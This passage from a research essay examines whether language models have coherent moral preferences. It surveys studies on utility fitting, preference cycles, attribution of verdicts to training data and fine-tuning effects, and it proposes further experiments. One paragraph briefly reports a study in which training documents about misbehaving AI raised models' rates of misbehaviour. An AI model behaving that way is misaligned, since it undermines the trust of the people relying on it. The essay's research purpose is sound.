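where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If *x* has a mean 1 point higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it should do so only 69% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible, and the researchers check the result on pairs that they left out of the fit.

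This formula allows some violations of strong stochastic transitivity, because some outcomes can be noisier than others. But the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time, so the formula never predicts a cycle of majority choices.

The fit improved steadily with models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, which at the time included GPT-4o, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found the same trend in 20 newer models that had to start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The models were choosing between tasks rather than making moral judgments, and all 20 tended to avoid questions that required an ethical judgment.

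### What a low rate of cycles can hide

A model can have a cycle rate below 1% and still be inconsistent about many outcomes. Suppose it ranks most outcomes clearly but chooses at random between any two from the middle third of the scale. A triple can form a cycle only if all three outcomes come from that third, which happens about once in 27 triples, and a quarter of those triples will cycle. The overall rate is 0.9%, even though the model has no settled preferences among a third of the outcomes. If the disputed moral questions were concentrated in that third, the cycle rate would barely reflect the model's inconsistency on them.

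A majority order without cycles can also conceal several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues found.

Averaging over the two orders removes another kind of inconsistency. When a model picks "A" whichever outcome comes first, Mazeika and colleagues record a 50–50 preference, whereas a researcher counting flips would record a reversal. They interpret the model's choices as indifference and, as evidence, show that averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the models simply had a habit of picking "A", because it cancels the effect of position in either case.

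Wasson and colleagues show that averaging can hide inconsistency in models' moral judgments. They asked five models which of two violations of moral principles was worse. They used six sets of violations, grouped by severity, and presented each set in two orders, making 60 combinations of model, set and order. In 36 of the 60, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when the researchers averaged each model's choices over all its sets and orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. These averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from individual combinations.

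Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were stable across changes of language, punctuation, phrasing and labels, and found high correlations. This suggests that the broad ranking is stable, but it is weaker evidence about close calls, because almost any two sensible rankings of a list that includes both a kayak and a devastating asteroid will correlate highly.

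### Improving an option one step at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for inconsistent preferences among outcomes that differ only slightly. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it instead prefers B to the improved version, but still prefers the improved version to A, its preferences are circular.

The researchers started from the same list of outcomes, which they count as 510. For each suitable outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions by changing a single property, making a ladder of seven steps from worst to best. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained. Each model compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, ten in each order. For each ladder and statement, the share of trials in which the model chose each step over the statement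 forms a curve with seven points, giving 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Curves that never fell, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

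The models could identify the better step when comparing steps directly. GPT-5.4 with reasoning picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 99.4% of the time. Yet in 41.4% of its curves, a better step did worse against an outside statement than the step below it.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size, since GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning did better than both larger models without it. Reasoning helped models outside that family only slightly, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it, so the evidence that reasoning makes models more coherent comes mainly from one developer's models.

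These results do not contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Noise in a ranking first causes errors between outcomes that are close in value, such as neighbouring steps on a ladder, and three outcomes drawn at random from a long list are usually much further apart.

### Is the ladder test too strict?

One lost trial out of 20 can make a curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues give win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an example of a coherent curve. If those were a model's true rates and every trial were independent, chance alone would make the measured curve dip somewhere more than half the time.

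The trials were far from independent, however. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which greatly reduces random variation, though some remains, especially when a model reasons at length before answering. Ajayi and colleagues describe a way to estimate how many dips are noise by resampling the trials, but they report no results from it, so nobody can tell how much of the 41.4% is real.

Even if every dip is real, the failure rate makes the curves look more disordered than they are, because a curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps up. If dips were equally likely at every step and independent of one another, GPT-5.4's score would correspond to a dip at about one step in 12, and Mini's to a dip at about one in 21. Other measures in the study also indicate that the curves mostly rise. On average, the best-fitting curve without reversals accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates.

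In another respect the test is too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would win exactly half its trials at every step and get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the smallest share of curves with a detectable upward trend, at 58%. Some flat curves are reasonable, since a model may prefer saving a life to any improvement in its bank balance. But a model can score highly by ignoring the improvements as well as by weighing them correctly.

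A dip may also come from the wording rather than the model's values, because every step on a ladder is a new sentence. A control ladder would help separate the two, such as seven descriptions of ever larger cities, each compared by population with 30 others. If models dipped as often on the control, the original ladders would be measuring a general lack of robustness.

Ajayi and colleagues think their results rule this out, because the models did worst on religion (43% on average with reasoning on) and personal freedom (39%), where people disagree, and best on life and species (89%), where people mostly agree. They suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing the contradictions in their training data. This explanation is close to inherited fragmentation, but it leaves out MacIntyre's history. The comparison uses three ladders about freedom, four about life and species, and only one about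 religion, so a single badly written ladder could account for the whole result on religion.

### Preferences that don't improve the work

A ranking fitted to a model's choices may not affect anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: policies, saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, and saving animals of different species. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, which is excellent for this kind of research.

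The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome was sometimes near the top of that model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Language models that could not see the promise then judged the two kinds of entry against each other.

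Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. A plain instruction to try hard improved the writing in 25 of them, so the models were capable of better work. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund, since their entries for harmful causes lost more often than entries with no cause attached.

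Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not incentives. One could object that a conscientious translator also does their best whichever charity benefits, so equal effort does not show a lack of preferences. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of assuming that a fitted utility function drives a model's behaviour. *Utility Engineering* provides stronger evidence of a link, since its largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions. But naming a favourite is much closer to the original test than writing a grant abstract is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in strategic games, where preferences measured by standard questions did not consistently explain how models played.

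This means that coherence in one format may not carry over to another. A model could rank 500 outcomes with almost perfect coherence and still reverse its advice about a family quarrel when the story refers to "the main person" instead of "I".

### Which values larger models share

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect this is because the models' pre-training text overlaps. If so, larger models may be converging on one of the many sets of priorities in that text.

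*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) provides some evidence about which moral priorities language models have. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 short scenarios were, on a scale from 0 to 4, and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. In one scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. The models tended to judge violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones.

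Kirgis also claims in the abstract that models differ more from one another as they become more capable, but the results support a narrower claim. Models from the same developer clustered together, so developers differ, but the trend Kirgis shows is that more capable models are further from people. Models that all move away from people in the same direction could become more alike.

Other researchers found the opposite trend on different questions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models were closer to people and varied less. The distance was proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) also found that larger models resembled ordinary people more on questions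 about utilitarianism.

Differences in the models tested may explain part of the disagreement. The self-driving car study included models as small as 0.27 billion parameters. These may be too weak to follow the question, so making them larger brings them closer to any sensible answer. Kirgis tested mostly large commercial models that could already follow the question. Making such models even larger might change which values they favour.

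### Making moral labels agree with one another

So far the evidence has come mostly from finished assistants, in which post-training could have supplied the order. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, looked for order in models that had only had pre-training. They used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which labels a set of statements true or false without being given any correct answers. It searches for the labels with the highest score, where

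score = Σ log *p*(label of a case | that case and all the other labelled cases) − a penalty for contradictions.

The sum is high when a model gives each label a high probability based on all the others. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck too early.

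Alizadeh and colleagues tested the method on 2,024 everyday moral judgments from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. For all four models, the labels matched people's judgments at least 81% of the time and were more accurate than the answers of the same models' chatbot versions. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 8B had scored barely above chance when asked directly, so the model had learned far more about ordinary morality than its answers showed.

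This is good evidence that moral text contains a large, orderly shared part and that pre-training captures it, but poor evidence about conflicts between traditions. On ETHICS, the other main benchmark, the method raised one model's accuracy on everyday morality from 67% to 96%. But ETHICS was built by having several people label each scenario and discarding those on which they disagreed too much. Norm Bank draws partly on ETHICS, so some of its material went through the same filter. Such a filter removes cases like abortion, where MacIntyre would expect fragmentation.

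ETHICS has separate parts for justice, deontology and utilitarianism, but no case has conflicting verdicts in different parts. A model judges whether an excuse is reasonable in the deontology part and which of two experiences is more pleasant in the utilitarianism part. It can therefore master each part without having to reconcile the three approaches.

The algorithm also searches for a single coherent set of labels, so finding one does not show that the model had only one. Researchers could test for fragmentation by running the algorithm on disputed cases many times, starting from different random labels. If the text contains several coherent outlooks, the searches should end in a few distinct sets of labels with similar scores. If the model has one outlook, most searches should end in the same set. The same searches on disputed non-moral questions would provide a control.

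### Reconciled or displaced?

If future models pass every test of coherence, they could have integrated the conflicting considerations in their training text, much as Stout thinks speakers have built a moral creole out of older languages, or one outlook could have displaced the others. For example, a model that ignored loyalty would have no conflict between loyalty and honesty to resolve.

There are some signs of displacement. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models from four families had very similar moral profiles, which roughly matched the morality of rich Western democracies. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer and larger models were more decisive about each scenario and usually favoured the option that followed the rules. They suspect that post-training penalises non-committal answers, which would mean that the models' orderliness comes partly from the developers' methods. Preferences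 can also be orderly even when hardly anyone would defend them. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

However, giving a value less weight is different from discarding it. The models in Kirgis's study still ranked the scenarios roughly as people did, and a model that had integrated every concern would also have to let some outweigh others.

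A moral ladder could help tell the two apart. A researcher could describe someone who considers lying to the police to protect a brother, and raise the brother's punishment one step at a time, from a small fine to a long prison sentence and then to death. The researcher could then repeat the ladder in the vocabulary of honesty and in that of family loyalty.

If the model has integrated the two values, it should switch from condemning the lie to accepting it at about the same point on the ladder in both vocabularies, and not switch back. If honesty has displaced loyalty, the model should condemn the lie at every step. If the model has inherited the fragmentation, the switching point should move when the vocabulary changes. A strict Kantian would also condemn the lie at every step, so the researcher should also ask what the speaker still owes the brother, as with Ben and the kidney. A model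 in which honesty has displaced loyalty should have little to say in answer.

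## Tracing conflicting verdicts to training documents

The tests so far use a model's verdicts to infer what it learned. Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can also start from the documents. If a model's inconsistency is inherited from fragmented moral language in that text, then when it gives opposite verdicts on two wordings of the same case, each verdict should trace back to a different set of documents, and the two sets should conflict.

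Training-data attribution is the attempt to link a model's output to particular training documents. The weakest evidence is a match, where the training text contains the same phrases as the model's answer or takes the same side. Influence estimates are stronger because they use the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) to calculate how much a document contributed to an answer. The strongest evidence comes from retraining the model with documents added or removed, since only this changes the suspected cause.

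### Documents and models that take the same side

In work first posted in September 2025 and since revised, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the politics of models with the politics of their training text. They sampled documents from six collections and had a language model label whether each one supported or opposed eight policies, such as more welfare spending or tighter limits on migration. A collection's stance on a policy is

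(documents for − documents against) / (documents for + documents against),

which runs from −1 to 1. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They put each statement in six formulations, with 12 different instructions and 30 repeats, which makes 2,160 answers per statement.

Across seven pairings of a model with its training text, the model's stances and the text's stances correlated at 0.88 on average. Ceron and colleagues call this result "associative rather than causal", and it is based on only eight policies. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of a single model, Olmo 3. For Pythia 12B, the correlation was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93.

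The correlation also depends on how the researchers worded the policies. Support is the left-wing position on four policies and the right-wing position on the other four. A hypothetical model that leaned left by the same amount on all eight would correlate at 0.90 with the documents in the Pile, the collection Pythia was trained on. The figure of 0.88 may therefore show little more than a shared left-wing lean in the models and the documents. It also cannot link a model to its own training text, because the stances in the four pre-training collections correlated with one another at 0.96 on average.

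Supreme Court cases allow a better comparison because there are more of them. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) took 32 cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights from a survey in which at least 1,500 Americans gave their opinion on each ruling. They asked eight models the same questions, 30 times each. They also searched five collections of training text for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B score how strongly each document supported the ruling.

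Two versions of OLMo 7B correlated with Dolma, their training data, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither correlated significantly with the survey respondents, and a direct comparison of the correlations confirmed that both were closer to Dolma than to any group of respondents. Exceptions among the other models included Llama 3 70B, which correlated about equally with its approximate training text (0.53) and with Democrats (0.48), and an older model, T0, which correlated significantly only with the public as a whole.

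These results suggest that models' leanings follow written text more closely than public opinion. They are weaker evidence that those leanings come from any particular collection of text, since GPT-4o, whose training text is secret, also correlated with Dolma. Llama 3 70B was both one of the models tested and the judge of the documents. If it tends to score ambiguous documents in line with its own leanings, that would inflate the measured match between the documents and similar models. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with human labels on a sample of 80 documents, so such an error is possible.

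### Why a matching average is not enough

Suppose 60% of the documents about a policy support it. One model supports the policy in 60% of runs, however the question is worded. Another supports it in every run with one wording and in 20% of runs with another. Both match the documents on average, but only the second has a contradiction between wordings to explain. Ceron and colleagues averaged over 72 versions of each statement, which removes the differences between versions needed to study why verdicts flip.

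A sharper test is whether models are least consistent where the documents are most evenly divided. Ceron and colleagues' counts allow a rough version of this test. The table gives the share in favour among documents that were either for or against, for the collections used to train Falcon2 11B (RefinedWeb) and Pythia (the Pile). It leaves out Olmo's collections because the published counts for them are labelled with the names of older datasets.

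| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive migration policy | 46% | 46% |
| Law and order | 43% | 42% |
| Open foreign policy | 61% | 59% |
| Expanded social welfare | 68% | 68% |
| Restrictive financial policy | 29% | 27% |
| Liberal economic policy | 26% | 27% |
| Liberal society | 76% | 75% |
| Expanded environmental protection | 79% | 77% |

Ceron and colleagues point out that stances on law and order were the weakest both in the training text and in most models' answers. However, documents about migration were even more evenly divided in both collections, and every model except Pythia leaned against restricting it. Pythia's answers leaned only slightly on migration and showed no clear stance on foreign policy, as the test predicts. But they also showed no clear stance on cutting public spending, which documents in the Pile opposed by nearly three to one, and they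 showed a clearer stance on law and order than the other models' answers did. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, so the data don't settle the question.

A model can have a stance near zero even if its answers to each statement are consistent. For example, if its answers always supported more policing and always opposed more surveillance, it could score zero on law and order. A proper test would compare each statement's flip rate with the documents about that statement. The flip rates could be calculated from the 2,160 answers per statement, but nobody has counted the documents for each statement.

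The researcher should also check whether each side has its own vocabulary. Documents could divide evenly on two issues, but with opposing sides using different words on the first and the same words on the second. If the model inherited the fragmentation of its training text, its verdict should flip with the wording on the first issue, where the wording reveals which side a text is likely to take. On the second, the model should be unsure however the question is worded.

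### Verdicts in six languages

One way to look for this link between vocabulary and verdict is to compare languages, because their speakers often grow up with different moral traditions. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open-weight models moral cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated three sets of cases, two from English and one from Chinese. A fourth set, UniMoral, contains judgments collected separately from speakers of each language.

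The models' verdicts differed substantially between languages. On UniMoral, their agreement with native speakers (where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese cases, the models agreed most with the Chinese annotators when the question was in Russian (0.51), though agreement was nearly as high in Chinese, English and Spanish.

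Agreement was lowest in Hindi, although a Hindi prompt should have brought the models closer to Hindi speakers if each language evoked its speakers' morality. Farid and colleagues argue that translation errors can't be the whole explanation, because UniMoral was not translated. But the models may simply be worse at reading Hindi and Arabic than English.

The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used another model to label the ethical theory behind each explanation from Qwen3.5 27B, the most accurate model. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties came first. The role of particular moral concerns varied between the two datasets. In the translated cases, words associated with care made a verdict of "permissible" more likely in four of the six languages. In UniMoral, how much the native speakers valued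 care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language.

To look for the sources of this reasoning, Farid and colleagues studied OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public. They used OLMoTrace, a tool that finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in that text. Across 26,382 English answers, only about 3.1% of the tokens were in such stretches. Over 90% of the matching documents came from one large web crawl, and 96.4% came from pre-training. Only 18% of the matches for Russian answers came from the main web crawl, and a much larger share of the matches for Chinese answers came from StarCoder, a collection of computer code.

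The model rarely copied long passages from its training text, and copying does not explain its accuracy, since correct and incorrect judgments overlapped with that text almost equally. The matching does not show what caused the verdicts, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge. A document can influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it, and a stock phrase can match thousands of documents that had no effect. Many of the matches were in computer code, which is an unlikely source of moral teaching, so many of them probably reflect stock phrases rather than influence. Most matches were also in the middle of the model's reasoning rather than in its final decision.

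Low overlap is weak evidence for Farid and colleagues' conclusion that the model learned general moral ideas from varied sources, because overlap would be low under almost any explanation that didn't involve copying. A better use of the tool would be to trace two opposite verdicts on the same case, in the same language, and check whether the matching documents also reach opposite conclusions.

### Estimating a document's influence

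An influence function estimates how an answer would have changed if the model had never seen a particular document. Let *L*(*z*) be the model's loss on a piece of text *z*, which is the penalty for predicting it badly. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian *H* is a table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's final parameters. The influence of document *z* on an answer *q* is

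*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

At the end of training, the loss gradients of all *n* documents should sum to zero. Deleting *z* removes its gradient from the sum, so the parameters move by about *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)/*n*. They move less in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving there would raise the loss on the other documents more. Multiplying this movement by the gradient for *q* gives the change in the model's loss on *q*. A positive influence means the model would assign *q* a lower probability without the document.

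Suppose an imaginary model has one parameter and 1,000 training documents. If the gradient is 3 for a verdict and 4 for a document, and *H* is 2, the document's influence on the verdict is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. Deleting the document would raise the loss on the verdict by 6/1,000, which would lower the verdict's probability from 50% to 49.7%.

To study a flip, a researcher would compare a document's influence on the two possible verdicts:

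Δ*I*(*z*) = *I*(*z*, "permissible") − *I*(*z*, "wrong").

The researcher would calculate this for both wordings of the case. If the model inherited its inconsistency from fragmented training text, documents from one tradition should have the largest positive values for one wording, and documents from a rival tradition should have the largest negative values for the other.

Real models violate the formula's assumptions because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. *H* is also far too large to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations. They removed every sentence they could find that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and trained small models with and without those sentences. For the cases that only the models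 trained on the full text got right, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as influential.

When influence methods used the contrast between right and wrong answers, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right property for constructions like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. A keyword search found the right sentences every time for reflexive pronouns, but it did worse than the best influence method on most other tasks.

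Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". But for facts, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Similarly, a document that ranked highly for a verdict on abortion might just be about hospitals. A moral tradition's arguments are also spread over many documents and worded in many ways, which should make them harder to trace than a fact about Paris.

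Different methods may also pick different documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods that used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning or shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little on how to rank the documents, and the amount of agreement depended on the task.

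Checking the estimates against real deletions requires many training runs. To measure the effects of removing 50 single examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small model 2,550 times, because each deletion needed 50 runs to average out random variation. Deleting single documents is also the wrong way to test a moral tradition's influence, since thousands of other documents would still contain the same argument.

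### Adding moral text

Fine-tuning experiments can show that text causes a change in a model's moral leanings. In *Assert, don't describe* (June 2026), Brazilek and Dunn reported results from 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. Each pair describes the same kind of situation, but the passages differ in one feature. In one pair, the first passage says there is a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, while the second says there is a "protocol".

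Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on sets of 100 passages, with five runs per set. They measured how strongly each model preferred a pro-animal answer over a rival answer with nearly the same vocabulary, across 50 questions. The score is the difference between the two answers' average log-probability per token. Before fine-tuning, it was 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with a feature than after training on the paired passages without it.

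| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013† |
| Explicit moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedged language | −0.142 | −0.095 |

† Not statistically significant.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models learn a moral position from text that asserts it, not from text that describes a scene. The moral vocabulary and hedging results fit this conclusion, but other results fit it poorly. The passages about severe harm describe injuries, such as an animal "bleeding from deep lacerations", and make no moral claim, yet they strengthened the pro-animal preference. The passages about certainty mostly concern facts, such as whether sensors had confirmed that an animal was there.

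The passages in each moral vocabulary pair also gave different reasons, with cruelty as the objection in one and contamination in the other. All five runs used the same hundred passages, so they don't show whether a different hundred would have had the same effect.

Even so, 100 short passages were enough to shift a moral leaning. Brazilek and Dunn measured only average preferences, so their result doesn't show whether such passages could also make a model contradict itself. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning a model on a mix of passages, some defending animal testing in the language of duty to patients and others condemning it in the language of suffering. If the model's verdicts on new cases then changed with the vocabulary of the question, training on conflicting text would have produced the kind of flip attributed to inherited fragmentation.

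An experiment on propaganda produced a similar result across languages. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training collection shared long passages with media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They continued pre-training Llama 2 13B on such media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the effect did not come simply from training on Chinese news.

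The effect carried over to other languages but was strongest in Chinese and in languages with similar writing systems. Commercial models also showed this pattern in a blind comparison, where human judges rated the answer to a Chinese prompt as more favourable to China than the answer to the same prompt in English 75.3% of the time. A body of text can therefore change a model's answers mainly on prompts that resemble it.

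The same may not hold for two moral vocabularies within English. Chinese and English share few tokens, but a Kantian and a utilitarian writing in English share almost all of theirs. A model should therefore apply what it learns from one more easily to prompts that sound like the other, which would make its verdicts depend less on wording.

These experiments started from models already trained on a wide range of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the text from the start of training, which comes closer to testing the effect of removing documents. Models pre-trained without documents about AI misbehaved less often than models trained with them. Adding documents about misbehaving AI, about 1% of the text, raised the rate of misbehaviour from 45% to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Removing documents can therefore change behaviour, but a shortage of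 good examples may matter more than the presence of bad ones.

### Removing one tradition's documents

The closest thing to proof of inherited fragmentation would be to delete one tradition from the training text and see whether one side of a contradiction disappears. Nobody appears to have tried this with a moral tradition, and such experiments can be too expensive even for narrower questions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified documents that activated internal features linked to harmful behaviour, but did not train models with and without those documents because of its limited budget.

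The kidney case shows how the experiment could work. Suppose a model recommends giving the kidney to Ana when the wording stresses total welfare, and to Ben when the wording stresses the right to be treated in turn.

1. Collect many cases in which the model reliably flips between these two wordings.
2. Find the utilitarian documents in the training text, and separately the documents that argue from individual rights.
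3. Train models from scratch on the full text, on the text without each of these sets, and on the text without an equal amount of unrelated material. Replace whatever is missing with neutral text, so that every model reads the same amount.
4. Repeat each training run with different random seeds.
5. Test every model on both wordings, and on matched non-moral questions.

The table gives invented results that would support inherited fragmentation.

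| Training text | Recommends Ana, welfare wording | Recommends Ana, rights wording | Flip rate on non-moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 80% | 25% | 10% |
| Without utilitarian documents | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Without rights documents | 83% | 70% | 10% |
| Without unrelated documents | 79% | 26% | 10% |

Removing a set of documents changes the verdict mainly in the wording that matches that set. The model favours Ben in both wordings when the utilitarian documents are removed, and Ana in both when the rights documents are removed. The non-moral flip rate does not change, so the model has not become more robust in general.

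If removing the utilitarian documents instead lowered support for Ana from 80% to 60% in one wording and from 25% to 5% in the other, the gap would still be 55 points. The documents would have affected the model's average leaning but not its sensitivity to wording. If every answer moved towards 50% and the non-moral flip rate rose, the removal would have damaged the model's general abilities.

Finding all the relevant documents is the hardest step, because utilitarian reasoning appears in health economics, charity appeals and arguments about traffic, often without any philosophical terms. Sindlinger and colleagues had the same problem with simple facts. After they removed the sentences that connected the two halves of each fact, the models' accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, partly because related text and lucky guesses could compensate. If a contradiction remained after filtering,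 the researcher would not know whether the hypothesis was false or the filter had missed too many documents. One remedy is to remove a quarter, then half, then all of the documents found, and check whether the flip rate falls steadily.

Researchers should test the models both before and after post-training, because post-training could reintroduce the missing values through the preference model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that such models inherit values from the models they are built on.

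This is affordable at a small scale. Training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 420 hours on one H100 chip. Three runs of each of the four versions would take about 5,000 hours. However, models this small may not give reliable moral verdicts.

MacIntyre's thesis is about everyday moral language, so it also affects which documents to remove. A researcher could remove the works of Bentham and Mill in one training run and everyday appeals to "the greater good" in another. If the fragments cause the contradiction, the model's verdicts should still conflict without the books, but not without the everyday appeals.

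## What training on human preferences does to conflicting outlooks

Retraining a model without certain documents would show how much its pre-training text contributes to its contradictions. Post-training adds another source of moral opinion, because the people who compare the model's answers also disagree about morality. Preference training could merge their outlooks into a single coherent one, average them, or keep one and discard the rest. Any of these could produce a low flip rate, so we can't tell which one happened by counting flips.

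### Stout's moral creole

The most hopeful account of mixed moral language is Jeffrey Stout's *Ethics after Babel* (1988), partly a reply to MacIntyre. Stout borrows the French word *bricolage*, which means making something useful from whatever is to hand, and argues that people who think hard about morality have always worked this way. According to *Forester, Bricoleur, and Country Bumpkin* (2008), Stout counts Aquinas among the bricoleurs because he combined ideas from Augustine and Aristotle as particular questions required. If Stout is right, one of the traditions MacIntyre most admires began by combining ideas from different sources.

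A mixture of languages can also develop into a creole. This happens when people who speak different languages have to improvise a way to communicate, and their children turn it into a full language with its own grammar. In *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, Quirk explains that Stout regards talk of human rights as a moral creole that people with very different ideas of the good life can all use. They also share platitudes, such as "Slavery is wrong".

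Stout supports this with an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson. To translate a foreign language, an interpreter has to assume that its speakers are right about most things. Otherwise the interpreter would have no way to determine what their words mean. People whose moral vocabularies can be translated into each other must therefore share many beliefs, so no dispute between them is hopeless in principle. *Doing God in Public* (Rowland Jones, 2011) quotes Stout's verdict that MacIntyre underestimates how far people agree about the good and overestimates how much agreement they need to reason together.

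Quirk accepts Davidson's argument but thinks it establishes too little. Two people can agree that one may not do evil to promote good and still disagree about a terrorist attack on an unjust regime, because one denies that killing the regime's passive supporters is evil. Quirk argues that they need more specific principles about such cases, or a shared training in judgment, and that liberal societies provide little of either.

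A Kantian philosopher makes a harsher objection in the London Review of Books' review of *Ethics after Babel*. The two sides on abortion hold principles that contradict each other, so nothing a bricoleur builds from both sets can have the support of every principle in them. The objection is strong against anyone who keeps every principle unchanged, but a moral creole could drop or limit some of them, just as a creole language drops much of the grammar of its parent languages.

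### Turning the metaphor into tests

Suppose some raters put honesty first and others put loyalty first, and the trained model gives a steady default verdict when the prompt mentions neither outlook. The table shows what to expect if that default is a creole, an average of the raters, or one side's outlook.

| Test | Creole | Average | One side's victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add raters to one side | Verdicts change only if the new raters bring new considerations | Verdicts shift towards that side | Verdicts change only if the majority changes hands |
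| Present a kind of case that no rater saw | A rule covering both values predicts the verdict | No rule predicts the verdicts well | The winning side's rule predicts the verdict |
| Ask for reasons | The model says when each value gives way, and its later verdicts agree | The reasons do not predict later verdicts | The reasons come from one side only |

Quirk's objection sets the standard for the last two tests. If a model's answers can't get more specific than "honesty and loyalty both matter," it has learned platitudes. To count as speaking a moral creole, it would need a more precise rule, perhaps that loyalty can excuse silence but never a lie that harms a third party, and it would have to apply that rule to new cases however they are worded.

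### How comparisons become a vote

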